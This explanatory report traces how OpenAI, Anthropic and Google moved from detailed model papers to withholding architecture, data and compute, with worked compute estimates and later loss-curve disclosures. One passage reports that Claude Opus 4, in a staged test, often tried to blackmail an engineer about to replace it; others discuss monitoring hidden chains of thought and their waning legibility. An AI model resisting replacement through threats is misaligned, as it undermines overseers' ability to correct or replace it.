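# Why frontier AI labs stopped publishing technical details, and whether it slowed their rivals

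## What did labs publish about their largest models up to 2022?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. All three companies are frontier labs, meaning they train models that are among the most capable of their time. Up to 2022, the leading labs usually introduced a large new model with a research paper that explained how they had built it. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, most have published test results and safety findings but not how they built their models.

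Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe how language models changed within a decade from scientific artifacts, such as Google's BERT and T5, to competing products with hundreds of millions of users. Companies published the papers of 2019 to 2022 in the middle of that shift, when they were already withholding a good deal, though seldom the things they withhold now.

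### How a language model is made

Engineers first choose the network's architecture, which specifies how many layers of calculation it has, how wide each layer is, and how the layers connect. Almost all large language models use a variant of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, which are numbers that start out random. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

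The engineers also gather text, much of it from the web, and software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words). During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. Engineers choose settings called hyperparameters in advance. For example, the learning rate controls the size of each adjustment, and the batch size is the number of tokens the program processes between adjustments. A later stage, post-training, shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to follow instructions. The 2020 version of GPT-3 had only been pretrained.

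A full account of a model would cover nine items. The table shows what OpenAI published about each one for GPT-3, mainly in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

| Item | What it covers | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers, widths, connections | Yes: 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide |
| Parameter count | The model's size | Yes: 175 billion |
| Data sources and proportions | Which texts, and the share of each | Mostly: five sources with shares, two of them barely identified |
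| Token count | Amount of text read in training | Yes: 300 billion |
| Hyperparameters | Learning rate, batch size and so on | Yes |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips, length of the run | Partly: Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster |
| Training compute | Total arithmetic operations (FLOP) | Yes: 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Code | The programs that ran the training | No |
| Weights | The trained parameters themselves | No |

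OpenAI published enough about GPT-3's architecture for a reader to check its reported size of 175 billion parameters. A transformer layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² parameters. Attention, the operation by which the model draws on earlier tokens, uses four square matrices (4*d*²). A further step, which is four times as wide in GPT-3, uses two larger matrices (8*d*²). GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives about 173.9 billion parameters. The parameters that represent the vocabulary make up most of the rest.

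Brown and colleagues were just as explicit about hyperparameters, listing the settings for each of their eight models, from 125 million parameters upward, so readers could see how the settings change with size. The smallest model used a batch of half a million tokens and a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴; the largest used a batch of 3.2 million tokens and a learning rate ten times lower. An appendix gives the optimisation algorithm, its constants and the learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rose over the first 375 million tokens and then fell to a tenth of its peak. Finding such values takes trial runs, which cost money. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, took the settings for its own 20-billion-parameter model from GPT-3's, as Ben Cottier reported in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies he completed for Rethink Priorities at the end of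 2022.

OpenAI listed its data sources and described how it filtered and weighted them. It started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered it down to 570 gigabytes, or roughly 400 billion tokens. The team trained a simple classifier to tell raw Common Crawl pages from text it trusted, such as Wikipedia, books and an earlier OpenAI collection of web pages, and kept mostly the pages that scored well. It also removed near-duplicates. During training, it sampled the better sources more often than their size would warrant. Common Crawl made up 60% of the mix, but the model saw less than half of the filtered collection, while it went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

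Brown and colleagues also disclosed that a bug in their filter had left some test material in the training text, and that retraining would have cost too much. They measured the overlap and left out several tests that appeared almost entirely in the training text. Outsiders with only the scores could not have known which ones to discount.

OpenAI described two book collections, together 16% of the training mix, only as "internet-based books corpora". Its description of the training run omits the number of chips, the duration and the cost. Anyone who wanted to repeat the work would have had to assemble the data and write the training code from scratch.

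### Working out training compute

Two of the published numbers are enough to derive a third, the total arithmetic that went into training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The program must then work backwards through the network to find out how to shift each parameter, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward reading. Two operations forward and four backward make six per parameter per token. For GPT-3:

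6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues got 3.14 × 10²³ operations because they used the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. Both figures leave out the attention operation, which typically adds less than 10%. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about 3,640 days, or ten years, to do that much arithmetic.

OpenAI applied the same method to its competitors' models. Google's largest T5 model had 11 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Its design uses only half the parameters on any one token, so the factor drops from 6 to 3, and its training compute comes to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-3's. OpenAI could make that comparison because Google had published the model's size, token count and design. The method must count only the parameters that are active for each token, which in some later architectures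 are a small fraction of the whole.

Researchers can estimate a model's training cost from its compute, but the estimate is less certain than the compute figure. Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million. He had to make assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran and what OpenAI paid for them, because the GPT-3 paper gives neither.

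GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens for each of its parameters. Brown and colleagues stated that they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual, a choice they based on earlier OpenAI research into how performance grows with scale. In 2022 DeepMind, the AI lab owned by Google's parent company, published a different rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, and used it for its model Chinchilla. Rethink Priorities estimated that a developer who followed DeepMind's rule could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. By publishing the rule, DeepMind gave its rivals a method that could save millions of dollars on a single training run.

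### Detailed papers, closed models

None of this amounted to full openness, and labs had begun to hold back models before GPT-3. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters and released only the smallest version. OpenAI at first said that version had 117 million parameters, according to Aalto University's course text *Rise of GPT and open source models*; later sources put it at 124 million. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and a larger one in August. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), it released four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms internally and with outside partners.

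OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it delayed the release because it feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. It later released the two largest versions, citing "minimal evidence of misuse so far" and what it had learned from partners and beneficial uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) treats the staged release as a way to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. It also notes that the first release did not include the training data. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that had trained a comparable model, doubted that the risks justified the delay but kept to OpenAI's timetable out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the matter.

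OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2's weights, but it described the architecture in a paper, in enough detail that Brown and colleagues could define GPT-3 largely by reference to it. For the next three years, the leading labs followed roughly the same practice, publishing the designs of their models but keeping control of the models themselves.

With GPT-3, OpenAI no longer planned an eventual release. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and received the model's continuation. They could adapt the model to their own tasks but never received a copy. DeepMind did not release Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model it described in December 2021, or Chinchilla, and Google did not release PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of April 2022. The papers on all three still described the architecture, training data and main hyperparameters.

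Google was the least consistent. In October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, Google published T5 with its weights, data and code. It released another very large model, the Switch Transformer, in early 2021, but did not release GShard, from a few months earlier, or LaMDA, a conversational model from January 2022. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason for withholding models, and that her managers were sincerely worried about generative models "falling into the wrong hands".

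Cottier put this pattern into tables. He studied nine models, GPT-3 and eight that resembled it, and recorded what each developer had made public:

- **Training process, architecture and hyperparameters:** published in all nine cases, according to his summary, though elsewhere he writes "almost always".
- **Training code:** withheld for five of the nine.
- **Training data:** released in full for one, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B.
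- **Weights:** closed to outsiders for every model in GPT-3's class until May 2022, when Meta opened its OPT-175B to researchers who applied for access.

Nine models are a small sample, and the way Cottier found them may make the labs look more open than they were. He started by searching a database of AI models for those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, so he could easily have missed a developer that disclosed too little for anyone to estimate its compute. He also asked specialists about other candidates and went through a list of recent Chinese models, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, at least, the tables and the papers both show that the companies explained their methods far more readily than they released code, data or weights.

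### Why companies published at all

Labs published details of their models even though a company that spends millions of dollars on a model has an obvious reason not to explain it to competitors. Cottier's best guess, which he labels as speculation, is that they did so mainly to make their results believable and to attract researchers. Other specialists can judge a result more easily when they can see how the lab got it. Good researchers want jobs where their peers can see and check their work, because prestige in the field depends on it. Academic habit was behind both motives, since many of the people who built these models had come from universities and expected to publish.

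GPT-3 fits this explanation well. Brown and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in the same year that OpenAI began to sell access to the model. The paper has 31 authors and a section listing what each of them did, including who wrote the fast low-level code for the chips and who first observed that a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its input. Such a credit can help an engineer get their next job, especially if readers can tell what the contribution was.

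Some companies also had commercial reasons to share part of their work. Nvidia, which sells chips, published the code for its Megatron language model, which encouraged others to train models on Nvidia hardware. It withheld the trained weights, which might have made that training unnecessary. AI21 Labs, which sold access to its own models, let newcomers use its interface free of charge to help attract customers. It kept its code and weights private because they could have replaced the access it sold.

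When a lab sells access to a model, publishing its method attracts researchers and adds credibility, but also helps rivals build a substitute. The benefits seem to have outweighed the risk while the models were mostly research projects. By the end of 2022 that was less clear, even at OpenAI. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) point out in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that GPT-3.5, the generation behind the first version of ChatGPT, never had a main technical document of its own. The information OpenAI published about it is scattered across research on instruction-following, product announcements and developer documentation. In a study finished a few months before GPT-4 appeared, Cottier thought it 70% likely that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become less open in what they published.

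## What have OpenAI and Anthropic withheld since GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page report. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's architecture, including its size, or the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI's stated reasons were "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report does say that GPT-4 is a transformer, pretrained on public and licensed data and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer.

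The GPT-3 paper at least partly covered seven of the nine items in a full account of a model. OpenAI gave no figures for any of them for GPT-4.

### What the GPT-4 report contains

Most of the GPT-4 report concerns test results. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, compared with the bottom 10% for GPT-3.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, it got 86.4% right, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also published poor results. GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and got 2 out of 5 on a school exam in English literature. Like the GPT-3 paper, the report discusses test material that appeared in the training data. OpenAI left out one large benchmark, BIG-bench, after finding parts of it in that data.

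OpenAI attached a system card, a document on the model's risks and what the company did to reduce them. The card includes some facts about training because they bear on safety. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an item-by-item review by the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, credits the company with explaining how it removed erotic text from the pretraining data and how it protected workers who label disturbing material. The review found nothing on the size of the dataset, the number of chips, the energy they used or the length of the project.

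The most technical part of the report is about forecasting. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token in a test passage, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average over all tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, measured their loss on code from its own codebase, and fitted a curve:

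L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here *C* is training compute, and *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. Each of the smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results. Such predictions are valuable because nobody can afford many trial runs at full size.

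OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the forecasts came close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

The GPT-4 Technical Report gives the formula OpenAI used to predict the model's final loss from its training compute, L(C) = *a*C^*b* + *c*, but not the values of *a*, *b* and *c*. Its graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. A rival could learn from the report that a lab can forecast a large model's performance from smaller ones, but not how to build models that scale so predictably.

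### Reactions, and Sutskever's defence

Researchers objected at once, for different reasons. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, said in Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* that she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. She also wanted to know about the emissions from training and the hours human evaluators had worked. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought OpenAI was simply protecting its market position. Others made fun of the company's name. Fortune (2023) quotes the founder of a German start-up who suggested asking OpenAI whether it would consider changing it.

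Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI argued that without knowing the training data, users could not tell which biases a model had absorbed or where they should avoid using it. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, saw little in OpenAI's record to justify trust. OpenAI had chosen the web pages for GPT-2 by the votes that links to them received on Reddit, a discussion site, and later used those pages to help filter GPT-3's data. Schmidt's company had mapped open reconstructions of such data and easily found awful material. He could make this criticism because OpenAI had described its earlier datasets well enough for outsiders to imitate them, which it did not do for GPT-4.

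The GPT-4 report lists OpenAI as its sole author, but a section at the end credits individual contributors for their work. OpenAI's engineers therefore still received public credit, which had been one of the motives for publishing, even though the report left out most of what readers would need to judge their work.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and then its chief scientist, defended the decision the day after the release in an interview with Vincent for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. Of the report's two reasons, he put competition first, saying that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason" but would become one as models grew more capable of harm. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research,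 he replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected that in a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

That answer conflates the decision to withhold a model with the decision to withhold its description. OpenAI had already withheld GPT-3's weights and code, but it had described the model at length. In March 2023 it stopped giving such a description. Sutskever was clearer about the second decision when Vincent suggested that OpenAI might fear copyright suits. He replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He didn't answer when Vincent asked whether the company could rule out pirated material. He saw merit in the argument that wider study of a model helps people develop safeguards, and pointed to the access that OpenAI gave some research institutions.

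Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but didn't think individual companies should make such decisions. OpenAI had partly addressed this concern in the report by promising further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

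### Earlier signs

Sutskever had expected OpenAI to become less open almost from the start, though his "we were wrong" suggests a change of mind. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI was founded, he wrote to Elon Musk, then one of its backers, that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the emails in March 2024, after Musk had sued it for abandoning its founding mission.

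Sutskever argued in 2016 that if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, open research would help an unscrupulous developer with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. He still thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped recruitment. This supports Cottier's guess that labs published partly to attract researchers.

OpenAI made a similar forecast publicly in its April 2018 charter. It wrote that it published most of its research, but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, while sharing more work on safety, policy and standards. The GPT-4 report roughly fits this forecast, since it includes a long system card but omits the model's architecture. The charter does not mention commercial competition as a reason for publishing less.

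### From GPT-4o to the GPT-6 series

OpenAI documented several later models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, mainly through announcements and product pages, which give the details customers need. The page for GPT-4.1, for example, lists the amount of text the model can take in at once as 1,047,576 tokens. Afridi and colleagues found that OpenAI shared less of the information researchers need as its models came into wider use.

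OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. The card describes a single network that handles text, images and audio, and much of the document covers the risks of a model that can speak, such as voice cloning and identifying speakers.

In September 2024 OpenAI began to withhold part of what a model writes. Its reasoning model o1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers, working through the problem in text, where it may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI showed users only a summary of this text, though it charged customers for the hidden tokens. The announcement included graphs in which o1's accuracy rose with training compute and with the time it spent on a problem, but the compute axes had no numbers.

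OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. A chain of thought is most useful for detecting bad intentions if the developer has not trained the model to make it look acceptable. An untrained chain of thought may contain offensive or dangerous material, so OpenAI did not want to show it to users. Hiding it also prevented rivals from using it for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, still matched o1 within months.

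When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a system made up of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each request. This made it harder to define full disclosure, since a user could not tell from a single parameter count which model had produced an answer. OpenAI also did not disclose the training compute, so outsiders had to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, but could not give exact numbers.

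OpenAI has continued to report unwelcome safety findings in the GPT-6 series. For example, it disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat less legible, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That matters to anyone who supervises the model by reading that text, but the disclosure reveals little about how OpenAI built the model.

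### The gpt-oss models

OpenAI partly reversed course on 5 August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone could download their trained parameters and, unlike with o1, read their full chain of thought.

The model card that OpenAI published with its open-weight gpt-oss models describes their architecture in more detail than the company had given for any large language model in years. Each layer has 64 attention heads, the units that look up earlier tokens, which share eight sets of stored information about those tokens to save memory. The card names the method that extends the models' reach to 131,072 tokens and explains a small learned adjustment that lets a head attend to nothing. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is an extended version of the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, so this detail also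 reveals something about OpenAI's closed models.

OpenAI could hardly have kept the architecture secret, because software needs it to run the weights. It was able to withhold details of the training, as a comparison with GPT-4 shows.

| Item | GPT-4 (March 2023) | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | "Transformer-style" | Yes |
| Parameter count | No | Yes: 117 billion, about 5 billion of them active for each token |
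| Data sources and proportions | Only "publicly available" and licensed data | Only general subjects, such as science and programming |
| Token count | No | Only "trillions" |
| Hyperparameters | No | No |
| Hardware | Microsoft's cloud; no type or number of chips | Nvidia H100 chips, 2.1 million chip-hours |
| Training compute | No | Not directly; the chip-hours allow a rough estimate |
| Code | No, apart from a testing framework | Code to run the model, not to train it |
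| Weights | No | Yes |

For GPT-3, OpenAI published a table of training settings, token count and compute but did not release the weights. With gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it did almost the reverse. Developers could use the model, adapt it and inspect its weights, but the model card did not tell them which texts to collect or how to set up a training run. Two days after releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model, without these details.

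### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which it had previously kept secret, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants AI developers to agree that none will train a model below a certain loss until it can monitor and understand its models well enough. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

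The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and a model OpenAI had not released reached 0.732. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the measure uses natural logarithms, so a loss can be converted back into a probability. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 means that it gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% on geometric average, since e⁻⁰·⁹¹ ≈ 0.40. For GPT-6.2 Astra the figure is about 47%.

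Rivals can learn a good deal from such a series. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that the loss barely moved between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from post-training. Pretraining then began to improve quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

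The figures even shed light on o1. Anthropic has scored OpenAI's models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 gives both sets of figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

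GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built o1 on a base model much like GPT-4o's and improved its performance afterwards. This would have been useful to a competitor in September 2024, but by November 2026 it was mostly of historical interest.

The series also has technical weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer tokens to predict, each harder to predict, so the loss per token can shift even if the model predicts the text equally well. thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this, and notes that OpenAI admitted the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement.

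OpenAI published the figures without model sizes, datasets, training methods or compute. Raschka, who praised the post as rare transparency, would have liked to see the same losses plotted against training compute. The GPT-4 report included such a graph, but showed only relative compute. If both axes were in real units, a rival could work out how much OpenAI gained from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

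### Anthropic

Anthropic has not published the architecture or parameter count of any Claude model, the first of which it put on sale in March 2023. In 2021 and 2022, it published papers on experimental models and gave their sizes, which ranged up to 52 billion parameters.

Anthropic explained its policy that same month in an essay on its approach to AI safety. It divides its research into capabilities work, which makes models better at tasks in general, and several kinds of safety work. It generally does not publish the capabilities work "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It decides case by case whether to publish alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended, because that work can also make them more capable. Anthropic's stated worry about speeding up the whole field differs from OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4, but a company protecting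 its trade secrets would withhold much the same things.

Anthropic publishes a great deal of safety research. In May 2024, for instance, its researchers identified millions of internal patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet that correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They studied a layer halfway through the network and described their method in a long paper, but did not give the number of layers or their width. Outsiders could apply the method to other models but could not repeat the experiment on Claude, because they didn't have the weights.

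Anthropic's system cards give more detail about how its models behave than about how they were trained. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, runs to about 120 pages. It reports that in a staged test Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. It describes the training data only by type: public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and text that Anthropic had generated.

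Outside evaluators who see a lab's internal information may not be free to publish it. In October 2026, METR used internal information from Anthropic to assess how far AI was speeding up research there. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, telling them that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

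Anthropic has nevertheless begun to release more about its internal work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives measures of how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. Then, on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI with a loss curve of his own. Kaplan (2026) remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data.

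The first Claude, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, and Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, had one of 0.237. Anthropic also plotted three models that it had not released, the best of which reached 0.225. These losses are not comparable with OpenAI's, because loss depends on the test text and the tokenizer. If they were, the first Claude would have been far better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparisons among Anthropic's own models are sounder, but loss does not capture every improvement. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had the same loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

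Kaplan supported sharing loss figures but objected to basing a limit on them alone, partly because they leave out the gains from reinforcement learning. A developer could also make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training. This would have almost no commercial cost, because customers pay for the finished model and never see the loss. If labs adopt common limits, the published numbers may therefore become less informative.

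On the same day Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included some that advanced the state of the art. McCandlish conceded that the disclosure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the matter had become too important to keep secret. California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold, so a rule based on compute alone could miss some very capable models. Anthropic has proposed lowering such thresholds to 10²⁵ FLOP.

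The statement gives a ceiling of about 320 times GPT-3's compute but doesn't identify the models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes post-training. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The ceiling also doesn't determine the models' size. By the usual formula, pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as pretraining one with ten times as many active parameters on a tenth as many tokens.

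## What did Google change after ChatGPT?

Google had published AI research for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic, and its rivals had built on it. OpenAI, for example, based its GPT models on Google's transformer. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) says that Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because it feared for its search business. Two newspapers later reported that Google had restricted what its AI researchers could publish. Both relied largely on anonymous employees, but their accounts can be partly checked against Google's own reports on its models.

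### Dean's instruction of February 2023

In February 2023 Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company. The Washington Post reported this in May, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Dean had until then run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Two unnamed people with knowledge of a staff meeting told the Post that Dean said there that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. They said Google would from then on share papers only after it had turned the work into products.

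A lot of research never becomes a product, so the instruction would keep some papers from ever being published, though taken literally it only delays them.

Google had tried to stop papers before ChatGPT, for other reasons. In November 2020, managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She left Google during the dispute early the next month, and says Google fired her. Dean's instruction concerned research that competitors could use, whereas her paper would not have helped anyone build a better model.

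The timing of Google's main language-model reports fits the reported rule. Google published the PaLM paper in April 2022, eleven months before it let outside developers use the model. It released the report on its successor, PaLM 2, in May 2023 along with products that already ran on it, and did the same with the first Gemini models that December. This is weak evidence for the rule, since a company in a hurry to sell its models might release the product and report together anyway. By 2025, some documentation came out after the product. Fortune reported that April that Google had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager".

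### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

In April 2023 Google publicly announced its next change, a merger of its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Google had started Brain internally and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. Hassabis later told Fortune (2026) that Google had faced a "classic innovator's dilemma", in which it had to risk disrupting its own search business before someone else did.

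DeepMind had operated for years without pressure to contribute to Google's profits (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). After the merger, the lab was responsible for both long-term research and Gemini, Google's answer to ChatGPT. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer says that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 were suddenly expected to build products. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* attributes the lab's stricter publication policy to the merger and reports that Gemini product teams got more resources than research teams.

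### The review and embargo reported in 2025

The Financial Times described that policy on 1 April 2025. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the central passage, which is unusually precise about how many people made each claim. The table also includes the article's account of individual papers.

| Claim | Whom the Financial Times cited |
|---|---|
| Tougher vetting and more bureaucracy made AI studies harder to publish | Seven current and former research scientists |
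| The lab was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Gemini look bad | Three former researchers |
| Authors often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing | Two people with knowledge of the matter |
| "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months | No separate count |
| DeepMind blocked a paper that showed Gemini to be weaker or less safe than its rivals, and another on weaknesses in ChatGPT | One current employee |

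The groups may overlap, so their numbers cannot be added together. The general claim that publishing became harder has the broadest support, and the claim about particular papers has the narrowest.

The two blocked papers also suggest that the review did more than protect technical secrets. One would have embarrassed Google and the other OpenAI, but neither, as described, would have taught a competitor how to build Gemini. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions both kinds of research, and ITdaily reports that DeepMind worried about appearing hostile if it exposed flaws in other companies' systems.

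One current researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Another source called a ban on publishing a "career killer" for a researcher.

According to Nolan, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. ITdaily reports that DeepMind acknowledged a change of policy but said it still shared a lot of research. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the lab did not block papers on security flaws, but published them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the problem. Neither DeepMind nor this person denied the six-month embargo in these replies.

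Hassabis, then Google's chief AI executive, went a little further in January 2026, when he told Albergotti that because of commercial pressure some work "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". He called this a shame, but understandable. He was talking about AI companies in general and did not mention the embargo. Google has confirmed that its policy changed, but the details still come from unnamed staff.

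### From PaLM to Gemini

Google's model reports are better evidence of what it withholds. In April 2022 it still published nearly everything needed to describe PaLM's training run. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, introduced a model with 540 billion parameters, which Google had trained on 6,144 of its own TPU v4 chips. The chips reached 57.8% of their theoretical maximum speed, counting all the arithmetic they carried out. Narang and Chowdhery attributed this partly to a change Google had made to each layer, which let two calculations that normally follow one another run at the same time.

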